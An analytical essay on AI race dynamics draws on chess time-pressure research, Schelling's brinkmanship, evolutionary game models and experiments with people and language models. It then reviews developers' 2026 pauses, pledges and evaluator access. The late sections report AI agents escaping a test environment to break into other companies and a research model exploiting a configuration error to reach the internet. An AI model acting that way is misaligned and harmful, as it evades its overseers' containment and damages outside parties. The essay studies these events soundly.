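Go may resemble an AI race more closely than chess does, but its players' interests are just as opposed. According to the USC U.S.-China Institute, people often contrast the local battles of chess with the many simultaneous battles of Go, which is played on a larger board. An AI race also has several fronts, including chips, researchers and customers. Go players can pass, and the game normally ends when both do so in succession, which looks a little like two developers agreeing to stop. But ending a game of Go early benefits one player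 at the other's expense, so players stop only when neither expects to gain more by continuing.

### What haste does to chess players

Chabris and Hearst (2003) compared games that top grandmasters played at different speeds. They used rapid and blindfold games from six editions of a tournament in Monaco, and slower, classical games between the same players. In the blindfold games, the players could not see the position. They used a strong chess program to identify blunders, which were generally moves the program rated at least one and a half pawns worse than the best one available.

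| Type of game | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | About 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | Less than 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Blindfold | About the same as rapid | 7.63 |

The difference in blunder rates between classical and rapid games was statistically significant, but the difference between rapid and blindfold games was not. If blunders were independent of each other, a player's chance of making at least one in 40 moves would rise from about 18 percent in a classical game to 24 percent in a rapid one.

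Chabris and Hearst considered this a substantial decline. In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, the psychologist Fernand Gobet disagrees because the players made only 36.5 percent more blunders with less than a sixth of the time. He also questions the statistics, because one blunder may lead to another and a few players may have made most of them. The program also caught only gross errors, while top players often lose by accumulating small ones. Haste could therefore harm play more than the count of blunders suggests.

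These games were also slower than blitz. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, studied three samples of games in which each player had five minutes, or about 7.5 seconds per move in a 40-move game. Even at that speed, players' results were closely related to their overall skill.

Time pressure seems to shrink the better player's advantage. In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) examined players of various strengths on an online chess server and then the games of world championship matches. In both cases, differences in skill predicted results less well when players had less time. In the Elo system, which rates players by their results, a 200-point lead corresponds to an average score of about 76 percent. If time pressure halved the effective lead, for example, the score would fall to 64 percent.

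Van Harreveld and colleagues conclude that slow thinking, such as working through possible replies, is at least as important for strong players as for weak ones. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, emphasised quickly recognising familiar patterns instead. They found that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played at only a slightly lower rating when he faced several strong opponents at once, with little time for each move. Van Harreveld and colleagues reply that a loss of 100 rating points would have dropped him to about tenth in the world.

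Both sides accept that experience helps players cope with haste. A computer model by Gobet needs about 150,000 learned patterns to approximate a grandmaster. AI developers have no comparable experience of systems more capable than any that existed before. The chess results may therefore understate how much haste would harm their judgement, though a company, unlike a chess player, can put more people on the problem.

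Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied how chess players' errors depend on skill, time and the difficulty of the position. According to Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?*, they used 24.6 million games from an online server and 880,000 games by top players. They looked only at positions with fewer than six pieces, where computers have worked out the result of every move. Players made more errors when a larger share of the available moves were mistakes. How often AI developers make errors may likewise depend on both how forgiving the technology is and how much time they have.

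Because computers had solved these positions, the researchers could tell a bad move from a good one even if the opponent failed to exploit it. AI developers have no such check, so if a company skips a safety test and nothing goes wrong, it may not know whether the system was safe or the company was lucky.

### Whose clock, and whose mistake

In blitz, the organisers set the clock and normally give both players the same amount of time. A player who moves quickly gives the opponent less time to think between turns, but doesn't reduce the time on the opponent's clock. AI developers put each other under pressure more directly. If a rival cuts its safety tests from ten weeks to five, a developer that keeps to ten may release its system five weeks after the rival. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they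 are in a race they cannot safely slow alone, and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

The players in AI development therefore create some of their own time pressure, and they could reduce it together. In blitz chess, by contrast, two equally good players who cared only about winning would gain nothing by agreeing to a slower clock, because both would blunder less and each would still score half the points on average. The weaker of two unequal players might prefer a faster clock, since haste reduces the advantage of skill.

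When a mistake harms everyone, a rival's error is a loss instead of an opportunity. Suppose that haste raises each developer's yearly chance of causing a disaster from 2 to 3 percent, independently of the others. With two developers, the chance that at least one causes a disaster rises from 4.0 to 5.9 percent. With five, it rises from 9.6 to 14.1 percent. Each developer therefore has a reason to want its rivals to take more time, and may even have a reason to help them avoid mistakes.

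### Schelling's altered chess

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling added a disaster that is worse for both players than losing, to make chess a better model of nuclear rivalry. Slantchev's lecture *Brinkmanship* (2005) explains two versions of this game. In the simpler one, disaster strikes as soon as one player has a knight across the middle of the board and the other has a queen across it.

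Two rational players will never let this happen, and the one who crosses first will get her way. If White moves her queen across first, Black will keep his knights back, because moving one across would bring disaster on him too. He can't make her retreat by threatening to cross anyway, because she knows he would rather lose the game.

In the other version, the referee rolls a die when the dangerous position arises, and disaster follows only if it shows a six. If both pieces are still across the middle after the next move, the referee rolls again. Black may now move his knight across to put pressure on White, since each roll carries only a one-in-six risk. He can even block his own knight's retreat, so that only White can end the danger.

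Suppose a player gets 1 if the rival retreats, 0 if the player retreats and −2 if there is a disaster. Let q be the probability that the rival retreats after the next roll, given that there is no disaster.

Retreating now pays 0.

Staying for one more roll, and then retreating if the rival has not, pays (5/6)q − (1/6) × 2.

The player should stay if q is greater than 0.4. Both players may reason this way, and if they both stay for four rolls, the chance of disaster is about 52 percent. This is brinkmanship, in which each side accepts a shared risk, hoping the other will back down first.

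The change fixes the main flaw of chess as a model of an AI race by giving the players an outcome they both want to avoid, so threats and restraint make sense. The repeated rolls also resemble the hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

Schelling's players create danger on purpose, to put pressure on the opponent. AI developers mostly create it as a by-product of trying to build better systems faster, and would prefer the same speed with less danger. They would therefore have good reason to use safety research that lowered the risk, whereas Schelling's players would lose leverage from it. A state that threatens war over a rival's AI project resembles Schelling's players more than a company that cuts its tests short does.

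Unlike the players in the example, AI developers also don't know the odds. If one player thought the risk per roll was one in 60 instead of one in six, she would stay even if she saw only a 4 percent chance that her rival would retreat. Her rival might expect her to give in sooner than she would, because he assumed she was as frightened as he was.

In Schelling's game, the danger comes from a die that a referee rolls, and the players cannot change its odds. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) includes accidents and problems of self-control among the sources of danger in a real crisis. Slantchev gives the example of the Six-Day War in 1967. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, sent troops into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, although he was unprepared for war. He may have underestimated how nervous this would make the Israelis. He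 later agreed to send his vice-president to Washington for talks, but Israel attacked two days before the vice-president was due to arrive. Better training and communication can reduce risks of this kind.

Schelling's altered game still has two players, an open board and fixed rules, and either player can normally end the danger by moving a piece back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, firms that have passed the safety threshold cannot undo their progress, so the danger continues until safety work catches up. If catching up took six more rolls of Schelling's die, the chance of disaster would be about 67 percent, even though both sides had already agreed to stop.

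## How people and language models play the race in experiments

Most of the models so far assume that developers can work out their best move. Researchers have begun to test how people, and more recently language models, behave in a small version of the AI race. The game they use comes from a model in which players tend to copy others who have earned more, instead of working out their best move.

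### How unsafe play spreads in a population

In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), pairs of developers race to complete a fixed number of development steps. Each developer works either safely or unsafely in every round. In the main example, as in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, safe work costs 1 and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. The two developers share a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish also wins a large prize, which they split if they tie. But a developer that always works unsafely has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings. If it works unsafely in only half the rounds, the probability is p/2.

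The population has 100 players and three strategies. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and the rest are conditionally safe, meaning they play tit for tat. From time to time a player compares its earnings with another player's. The more the other player has earned, the more likely the first is to copy its strategy. Players also occasionally switch strategies at random.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than income from the market. Suppose the prize is worth 10,000 and a safe developer needs 100 rounds to win it. Han and colleagues measure earnings per round, so a developer that finishes sooner earns more. The payoffs below leave out the small income from the market.

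Two safe developers get 50 each per round.

Two unsafe developers get 75(1 − p) each.

An unsafe developer gets 150(1 − p) against a safe one, which gets nothing.

Both developers are better off if both are safe when 50 > 75(1 − p), which means p must be above one third. But safe play has the advantage in the population only if it does better when half the players are safe and half are unsafe. This requires 50 + 0 > 150(1 − p) + 75(1 − p), so p must be above 0.78. If unsafe work has speed s, the two boundaries are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where unsafe play spreads although everyone would earn more if all were safe.

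These boundaries fit the four basic games. With the payoffs above, the race is a Deadlock when p is below one third and a prisoner's dilemma when p is between one third and two thirds. Above two thirds it is a stag hunt, but unsafe play has the larger basin of attraction until p reaches 0.78.

Retaliation does not help in a short race. A conditionally safe player falls behind an unsafe rival in the first round and never catches up, so conditional safety spreads under the same condition as unconditional safety. More rivals widen the dilemma zone. With five developers it extends from 0.33 to 0.94, because a single unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from the others.

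When the chance of a setback is below one third, unsafe development is the better choice in the model, because the extra speed outweighs the occasional setback. A regulator who punished all unsafe development would therefore suppress useful risk-taking as well as harmful racing. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reviews later versions of the model. When regulators in these versions punish unsafe development only where developers have voluntarily committed to safety, unsafe development falls sharply in the dilemma zone and useful risk-taking survives.

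The amount of unsafe play also depends on which developers compete with each other. In simulations from *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, unsafe play was much less common when a few players had many rivals and most had only a few. It hardly changed when each player had four neighbours on a regular grid.

In a long race, income from the market outweighs the prize. If nobody inspects the developers, two safe ones earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p) each, so unsafe work is better for both when p is below 0.5. But conditionally safe players have the advantage over unsafe ones when p is above 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, caution spreads although it lowers average earnings, and Han and colleagues suggest that policy should encourage risk in this range.

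That advice depends on a doubtful assumption in their formulas, that a conditionally safe player runs no risk of a setback when it copies an unsafe rival, even though it does the same unsafe work. If it ran the same risk as its rival, the lower boundary would rise from 0.25 to 0.5 and this dilemma would disappear. Han and colleagues get the same result when they assume that a setback also wipes out the rival's earnings. So the case for encouraging risk in long races is weaker than the case for restraining it in short ones.

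### People in a two-player race

A few AI companies may not behave like a hundred players who copy each other, so it helps to see how people play the race. Fernández Domingos and Han turned the model into an online game for pairs of people, each acting as a company. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. Races were designed to last at least five rounds and nine on average.

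The player with the most steps at the end won a prize of 100 units, and tied players split it. Only a player that won or tied could then suffer a setback, which wiped out its prize and its earnings from every round. The risk rose in proportion to the player's share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Between rounds, players could see each other's last move, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

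Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's general taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between six gambles, to be related to how often they chose the unsafe move. But participants made unsafe moves about 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

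The first result is surprising because the two levels of risk create very different incentives. The table gives the expected earnings of players who always make the same move, calculated from the paper's formulas. When the share of safe players in the population is above the threshold in the sixth column, a player does better by always playing safe than by always playing unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Safe against safe | Unsafe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe | Safe against unsafe | Share of safe players needed | Unsafe moves observed |
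|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Never enough | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 3% | 56% |

For example, suppose the maximum risk is 60 percent and a share x of the other players are always safe.

Always playing safe pays 59x + 5.4(1 − x).

Always playing unsafe pays 48.6x + 27.2(1 − x).

The two are equal when x is about 0.68. Someone who expected half of the others to play safe should therefore race at 60 percent and play safe at 90 percent. If participants had chosen between these two plans and calculated carefully, their behaviour should have changed a great deal, but the experiment detected no change.

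Against a rival who is always safe, a player can also make one unsafe move and then play safely, which wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, this plan has only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and the player can expect about 99 units instead of the 59 from an average tie. Two players who are always safe are therefore not in equilibrium at any of the three levels of risk. Polborn's model has the same difficulty, because a very small cut in safety can decide a close race.

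These subtler plans do not explain the result either, because they also predict a large change between 60 and 90 percent risk. Fernández Domingos and Han worked out the equilibria when players can also copy their rival's last move, starting either safely or unsafely. At 10 and 60 percent risk, players start unsafely in every equilibrium and keep racing. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both to start safely and then copy each other. This equilibrium rests on an odd threat, in which the player who loses the race does better than the winner. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a player who starts safely and then copies ends up half a step behind. In a nine-round race, that player keeps 16.6 units, while the winner can expect only 11.8 because only the winner faces the 90 percent risk.

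Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted a version of the evolutionary model to their data. With its standard settings, the model predicts almost no safe play at 60 percent and almost no unsafe play at 90 percent. It comes close to what people did only if its simulated players are barely more likely to copy someone who has earned more, and often switch strategies at random. With that much randomness, a model can match average behaviour without explaining much of it.

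The researchers added the races with a maximum risk of 10 percent after seeing the first results. People made unsafe moves 64 percent of the time in these races, more often than in either of the other groups, and both differences were statistically significant in a direct comparison. One figure caption in the paper reverses the direction, but the averages are clear. However, the groups were recruited at different times and came from different places. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group, 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group. The difference was no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics, so this is weak evidence that the level of risk mattered.

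### What seemed to make people race

The paper's best-known claims come from exploratory analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han ran after their predictions failed. Researchers who explore data can try many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance, so these results need to be confirmed in a new experiment. The regressions cover 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round on.

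Most clearly, people tended to copy their rival's last move. In the simpler regressions, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had made one. That would raise a 50 percent chance of an unsafe move to about 70 percent. This fits behavior in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where people often play something like tit for tat.

Restraint between rivals depends on replies of this kind, but they also let one unsafe move set off a series of others, as when two tit-for-tat players keep retaliating after a false alarm.

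The strength of the effect is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned a different regression, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play. In that regression, a rival's unsafe move raises the odds of unsafe play by a factor of only about 1.3, and the result just misses the usual threshold for significance. The factor is 1.9 in the nearest equivalent without pair-specific levels. Part of the pattern may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs, although early retaliation could itself have caused those differences.

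The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe moves is weaker than the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, suggests. When both players had just moved safely, the odds of an unsafe move were about a quarter lower for each extra step of lead. This difference was barely significant in one version of the regression and not significant in another. When players had just made an unsafe move themselves, a larger lead was instead associated with higher estimated odds of another. In the simplest regressions that included race position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to make unsafe moves.

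Players who were behind also had a reason other than fear to take more risks. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could move unsafely at almost no risk and earn 1.4 more units in every round. In a real race, a developer that is behind might well cause a disaster by acting unsafely.

Players who made an unsafe first move were more likely to make unsafe moves later. Early moves may influence later ones, or some people may be more inclined to race from the start. To separate these explanations, researchers could pair each participant with a computer that makes its first moves at random. They could also assign the lead at random. In the existing data, players are often ahead because they have already moved unsafely, so it is hard to isolate how the lead itself affects their play.

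Few other experiments combine speed with a danger that builds up. According to Fernández Domingos and Han, people in contest experiments often take more risks when they are otherwise unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the reward. These experiments usually don't involve a long race. Daniel Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002) does, using a repeated patent race in which progress was uncertain, but it is closer to the patent races of Harris and Vickers than to a contest in which speed can cause a disaster.

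### Language models in the same race

Researchers increasingly use language models as cheap substitutes for human participants. The models may also come to advise companies or make decisions for them, so how they play matters in itself. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven commercial models play the same two-player race, each against a copy of itself (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026).

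The models differed widely in how often they made unsafe moves. Over the first five rounds, the rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was close to the human average of 56 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

The next table shows how often five of the models and the people in the earlier experiment made unsafe moves at each level of maximum risk. Each model's figure at each level comes from only 20 players in ten races, and the human figures leave out the first round.

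| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models became more cautious as the risk rose, while GPT-5-nano was cautious throughout. Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply, making unsafe moves almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Its overall rate of unsafe moves was 33 percent, so it must also have played almost entirely safely when the maximum risk was 60 percent.

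At each level of risk, Claude Opus 5 chose whichever of the two simplest strategies, always safe or always unsafe, gives a pair the higher total. At 10 percent risk, two unsafe players expect 61.2 each, slightly more than the 59 each for two safe players. At the higher levels, two unsafe players expect far less than two safe ones. The result is less impressive than it would be against a stranger, because the model played a copy of itself. A model whose choices depend mainly on the stated risk will nearly always find that its copy chooses the same move, which removes most of the doubt about the other player that makes a stag hunt difficult.

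GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as the human average, but it played differently. Pham and colleagues used a program to group the first five rounds of each player's race by similarity and found eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among the people. GPT-5-nano followed three of them in 95 percent of its races, and Claude Opus 5 followed only two. Just over half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none of the eleven.

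The models also differed in what they responded to. The rival's last move best predicted what people did next, as it did for Claude Sonnet 5. The best predictor for GPT-5-nano was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk. A researcher who used one of these models to predict how people would respond to a broken promise could therefore be wrong even if the model matched people's average behavior.

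### Whether the models understood the game

A model can make a sensible-looking series of moves without following the race. To test for this, Pham and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven, various questions about the game.

| Type of question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Working out the final result | 53.3% |
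| Reconstructing the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Qwen could recite the rules but mostly could not apply them as the race went on. When Pham and colleagues gave it the result of the relevant calculation, its overall accuracy rose from 52 to 76 percent. The larger commercial models may well do better, but the audit does not cover them. We therefore cannot tell from their moves alone whether they calculated the risks or reacted to the word "unsafe".

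Qwen also played differently when only the wording of the game changed. Pham and colleagues presented the same rules through eight stories. Qwen never made an unsafe move at any level of risk when the story was about technology, but it made unsafe moves in up to a third of cases with some of the other stories.

They also replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories led to different behaviour from a neutral description when P meant safe, and none did when Q meant safe. The choice of letters was partly confounded with other differences between the runs, and Qwen failed a comprehension test for this version, so the exact numbers mean little. The results are still a strong reason not to treat such games as a measure of how a model weighs danger against speed.

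Telling models what character to play had a still larger effect. Pham and colleagues told some models that they were playing an executive with one of six attitudes to risk. Changing the attitude from the most cautious to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The 98-point rise was in GPT-5.4-nano, which had hardly reacted to the actual risk. Among people, measured taste for risk had almost no connection with unsafe play. If a company asked such a model whether to shorten a safety test, the answer might depend more on how the company described itself than on the danger.

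In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Han and colleagues' model predicts a larger dilemma zone in larger groups, but these results are a poor test of it because the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level.

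These races show why it is hard to judge how being in the lead affects behavior. With no instruction about character, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent of the time when it was last. With the boldest attitudes to risk, it made them 63 percent of the time when leading or tied and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that the second pattern arises because players who race more are more likely to end up in front. The human data could be distorted in the same way.

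### What small prizes and private risk leave out

The prize in the human experiment was worth £2, and participants could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed payment of £2. For two players who always raced, raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent reduced each player's expected earnings from about 54 pence to 14 pence. Some participants may have thought a difference of 40 pence was too small to be worth working out what to do. Larger stakes might make players more careful, but they might also make them react more strongly to a rival, so we can't assume that companies would take less risk than the participants did.

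A setback also took away only winnings, so nobody could end up worse off than before the race. It struck only a player who had taken the risk and then won or tied. With advanced AI, people worry most about a disaster that also harms those who were careful.

The payoffs in the experiment can show what difference this makes. Suppose that with a maximum risk of 60 percent, a setback wiped out both players' earnings. The share of safe players needed to make safety worthwhile would rise slightly, from 68 to 71 percent. At 90 percent it would rise from 3 to 12 percent. Sharing the loss makes restraint less attractive because a careful player who loses the race can no longer count on keeping its small earnings. (In Han and colleagues' short races, it makes almost no difference, since a safe player who loses has hardly anything to lose.)

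The result changes considerably if a disaster also causes new harm. Suppose each player loses a further 100 units in a disaster, and that always playing unsafe brings a 60 percent chance of disaster whether one player does it or both. If the rival races, this extra loss is the same whatever a player does, so it cancels out, as in Tan's "suicide region". If the rival is safe, a player that races adds an expected loss of 60 units to its own result. The share of safe players needed then falls from 71 to 26 percent. An experiment with a real shared loss would therefore test whether a common danger makes people trust each other enough to hold back, which the existing experiment could not do.

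Participants also could not talk, make promises, inspect each other's work or punish a rival except by racing. They had two minutes for each decision and never met their rival again. AI companies have more time, more information and more ways to respond, but they have investors to satisfy and more than one competitor. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that future experiments test monitoring, commitments, liability and a coordinated slowdown.

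Role-playing games allow some of these moves. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri, 2025) draws on sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants act for governments and companies that are developing AI. Players can bargain and come up with plans that the game's designers did not foresee, which is impossible in an experiment where they can only press one of two buttons. But no money or lives depend on the result, and the outcome of a crisis depends partly on the judgement of the people who run the game. Many things also differ between sessions, so role-play is better suited to finding out how an agreement might break down than to estimating how often it would.

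## What AI developers did in 2025 and 2026

AI companies compete for far larger prizes than the participants in any experiment, and some of them slowed down in 2026, at least briefly. The companies' behaviour can test the models only where the models make different predictions.

### How close the rivals were

Amodei wrote that American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). By September 2026 Anthropic seemed to be in front. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and beating OpenAI. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought other companies would struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

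These judgements are rough. Amodei gave his estimate while explaining how much Anthropic would sacrifice by delaying, and that sacrifice looks bigger if the race is close. Outsiders also see mainly the models that companies release, and a ranking of those would have left out Claude Mythos. Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that this unreleased model could find security flaws that had gone undetected for nearly two decades, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts.

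The stakes are clearly large but hard to measure. Karpf mentions Anthropic's claim of a $30 trillion market, but that is what all sellers together might one day earn, which is a poor measure of what one developer gains by racing. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, the largest initial public offering in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). That sum reflects what investors expect Anthropic to earn, probably assuming the race continues. Axios estimates that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI, but the share depends heavily on which companies one counts. None of these figures measures how much better off developers would be if they all held back.

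The racing view, Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, and the argument for deterrence by sabotage lead us to expect the following:

| Event | If racing is the only equilibrium | If shared danger can sustain pacing | If threats of sabotage keep the race stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer finds a hole in its own security | It pauses if the repair is worth the lost time | The same | The same |
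| A rival slows down | It carries on | It slows down too, once it can see the rival's restraint | States check for hidden work |
| Outsiders offer to inspect | It lets them in if this costs little speed | It wants inspectors at every developer | States want inspections that would reveal a bid for dominance |
| One developer gets well ahead | The leader can afford more caution | The leader waits for safety work to catch up | Rival states threaten the leader's project |

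### The letter and the summer pauses

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI worldwide. In late July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The tools were for use only if a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, but wrote that the world may need to slow down "at some point in the future", according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

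The signatories wrote that competitive pressure kept any company from slowing down alone, which Axios called a classic prisoner's dilemma. It could equally be a stag hunt, because the letter does not show whether a company would race if it were sure that its rivals would hold back. The letter is evidence against Deadlock, since its signatories think joint restraint may be better than a race. But the employees who signed may have different preferences from the people who run and finance the companies.

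A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training.

A company whose agents have just attacked outsiders has good reason to pause whether or not it cares what its rivals do. Suppose we think OpenAI is equally likely to be a company that would cooperate with its rivals or one that would always race. If the cooperative company would pause after such a breach 90 percent of the time and the racing one 80 percent of the time, OpenAI's pause raises the probability that it would cooperate only from 50 to 53 percent.

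In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) wrote that by mid-August the whole frontier looked "sort of paused", and compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag. He noted that the companies had no formal agreement. Firms can restrain each other without one, as Rotemberg and Saloner's colluding firms do, but these developers may simply have reacted to the same events. Siegler mentions a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before their wide release, which would give every developer a reason to wait. We would need to see one company speed up and the others respond before concluding that they were cooperating.

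### Amodei's call and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for pacing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had begun to help build its own successors and that a more capable group of agents that behaved as OpenAI's had could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to giving evaluators that access.

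That commitment slows a company only a little, so one determined to race could make it. But a company hoping for mutual restraint would also make it first, because it could not rely on its rivals' promises without a way to check them. Amodei describes the evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment to pace.

Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also let evaluators in. Elon Musk, who heads xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

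Musk's version could make restraint harder. If developers continue their research but release less of it, their rivals will take longer to discover how far they have progressed, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pace only if that lag is short enough. Holding back releases also does nothing to prevent accidents inside a company. Hugging Face fell victim to agents that were still at an early stage of development, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem.

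Governments were less welcoming. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei wanted both a slowdown and limits on China's access to advanced chips. China therefore has less reason to accept the plan than the laggard Stafford and Trager describe, which gets technology in return for restraint.

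Trump's answer fits the racing view, and neither government replied with a threat of sabotage. But states would probably keep preparations for sabotage secret, so these statements are weak evidence against deterrence. The United States and China took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to communicate in this way, but any two governments that feared an accident would want this too.

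### Eleven days in September

Later in September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. During the pause, it used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted research environments, then fixed the weaknesses they found. It resumed training on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

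OpenAI later described the 11-day pause as having "a real competitive cost", but its effect on OpenAI's position is hard to judge. If the typical gap between American developers is three months, the pause was about an eighth as long. OpenAI restarted once it had made its repairs, regardless of what its rivals were doing. This fits both a firm protecting its own security and Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategies. In their model, however, an equally advanced rival would also wait.

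The public record is too thin to show whether anyone waited for OpenAI. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI says that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Rivals could also have been slow to learn that OpenAI had resumed training. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) appeared on 24 October, more than three weeks after the restart. A rival that relied on the press could have believed, for twice as long as the pause had lasted, that OpenAI was still paused. A pause that can end without immediate notice gives a rival much less reassurance than the permanent stops in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*.

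### Evaluators inside the companies

In late September the leading American developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. A developer gives up almost nothing by signing such a promise, so it would sign whether it meant to race or hoped to cooperate, and its later actions are better evidence of its intentions.

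By 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised. He concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has not delivered full employee-like access either, partly because both companies have trade secrets to protect.

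This is the clearest case in 2026 of one developer copying another's restraint. It resembles tit for tat, except that the second move was weaker than the first. The racing view can also explain it. An evaluator takes up some staff time but does not stop a training run, and a company would look bad if it refused after its main rival had agreed.

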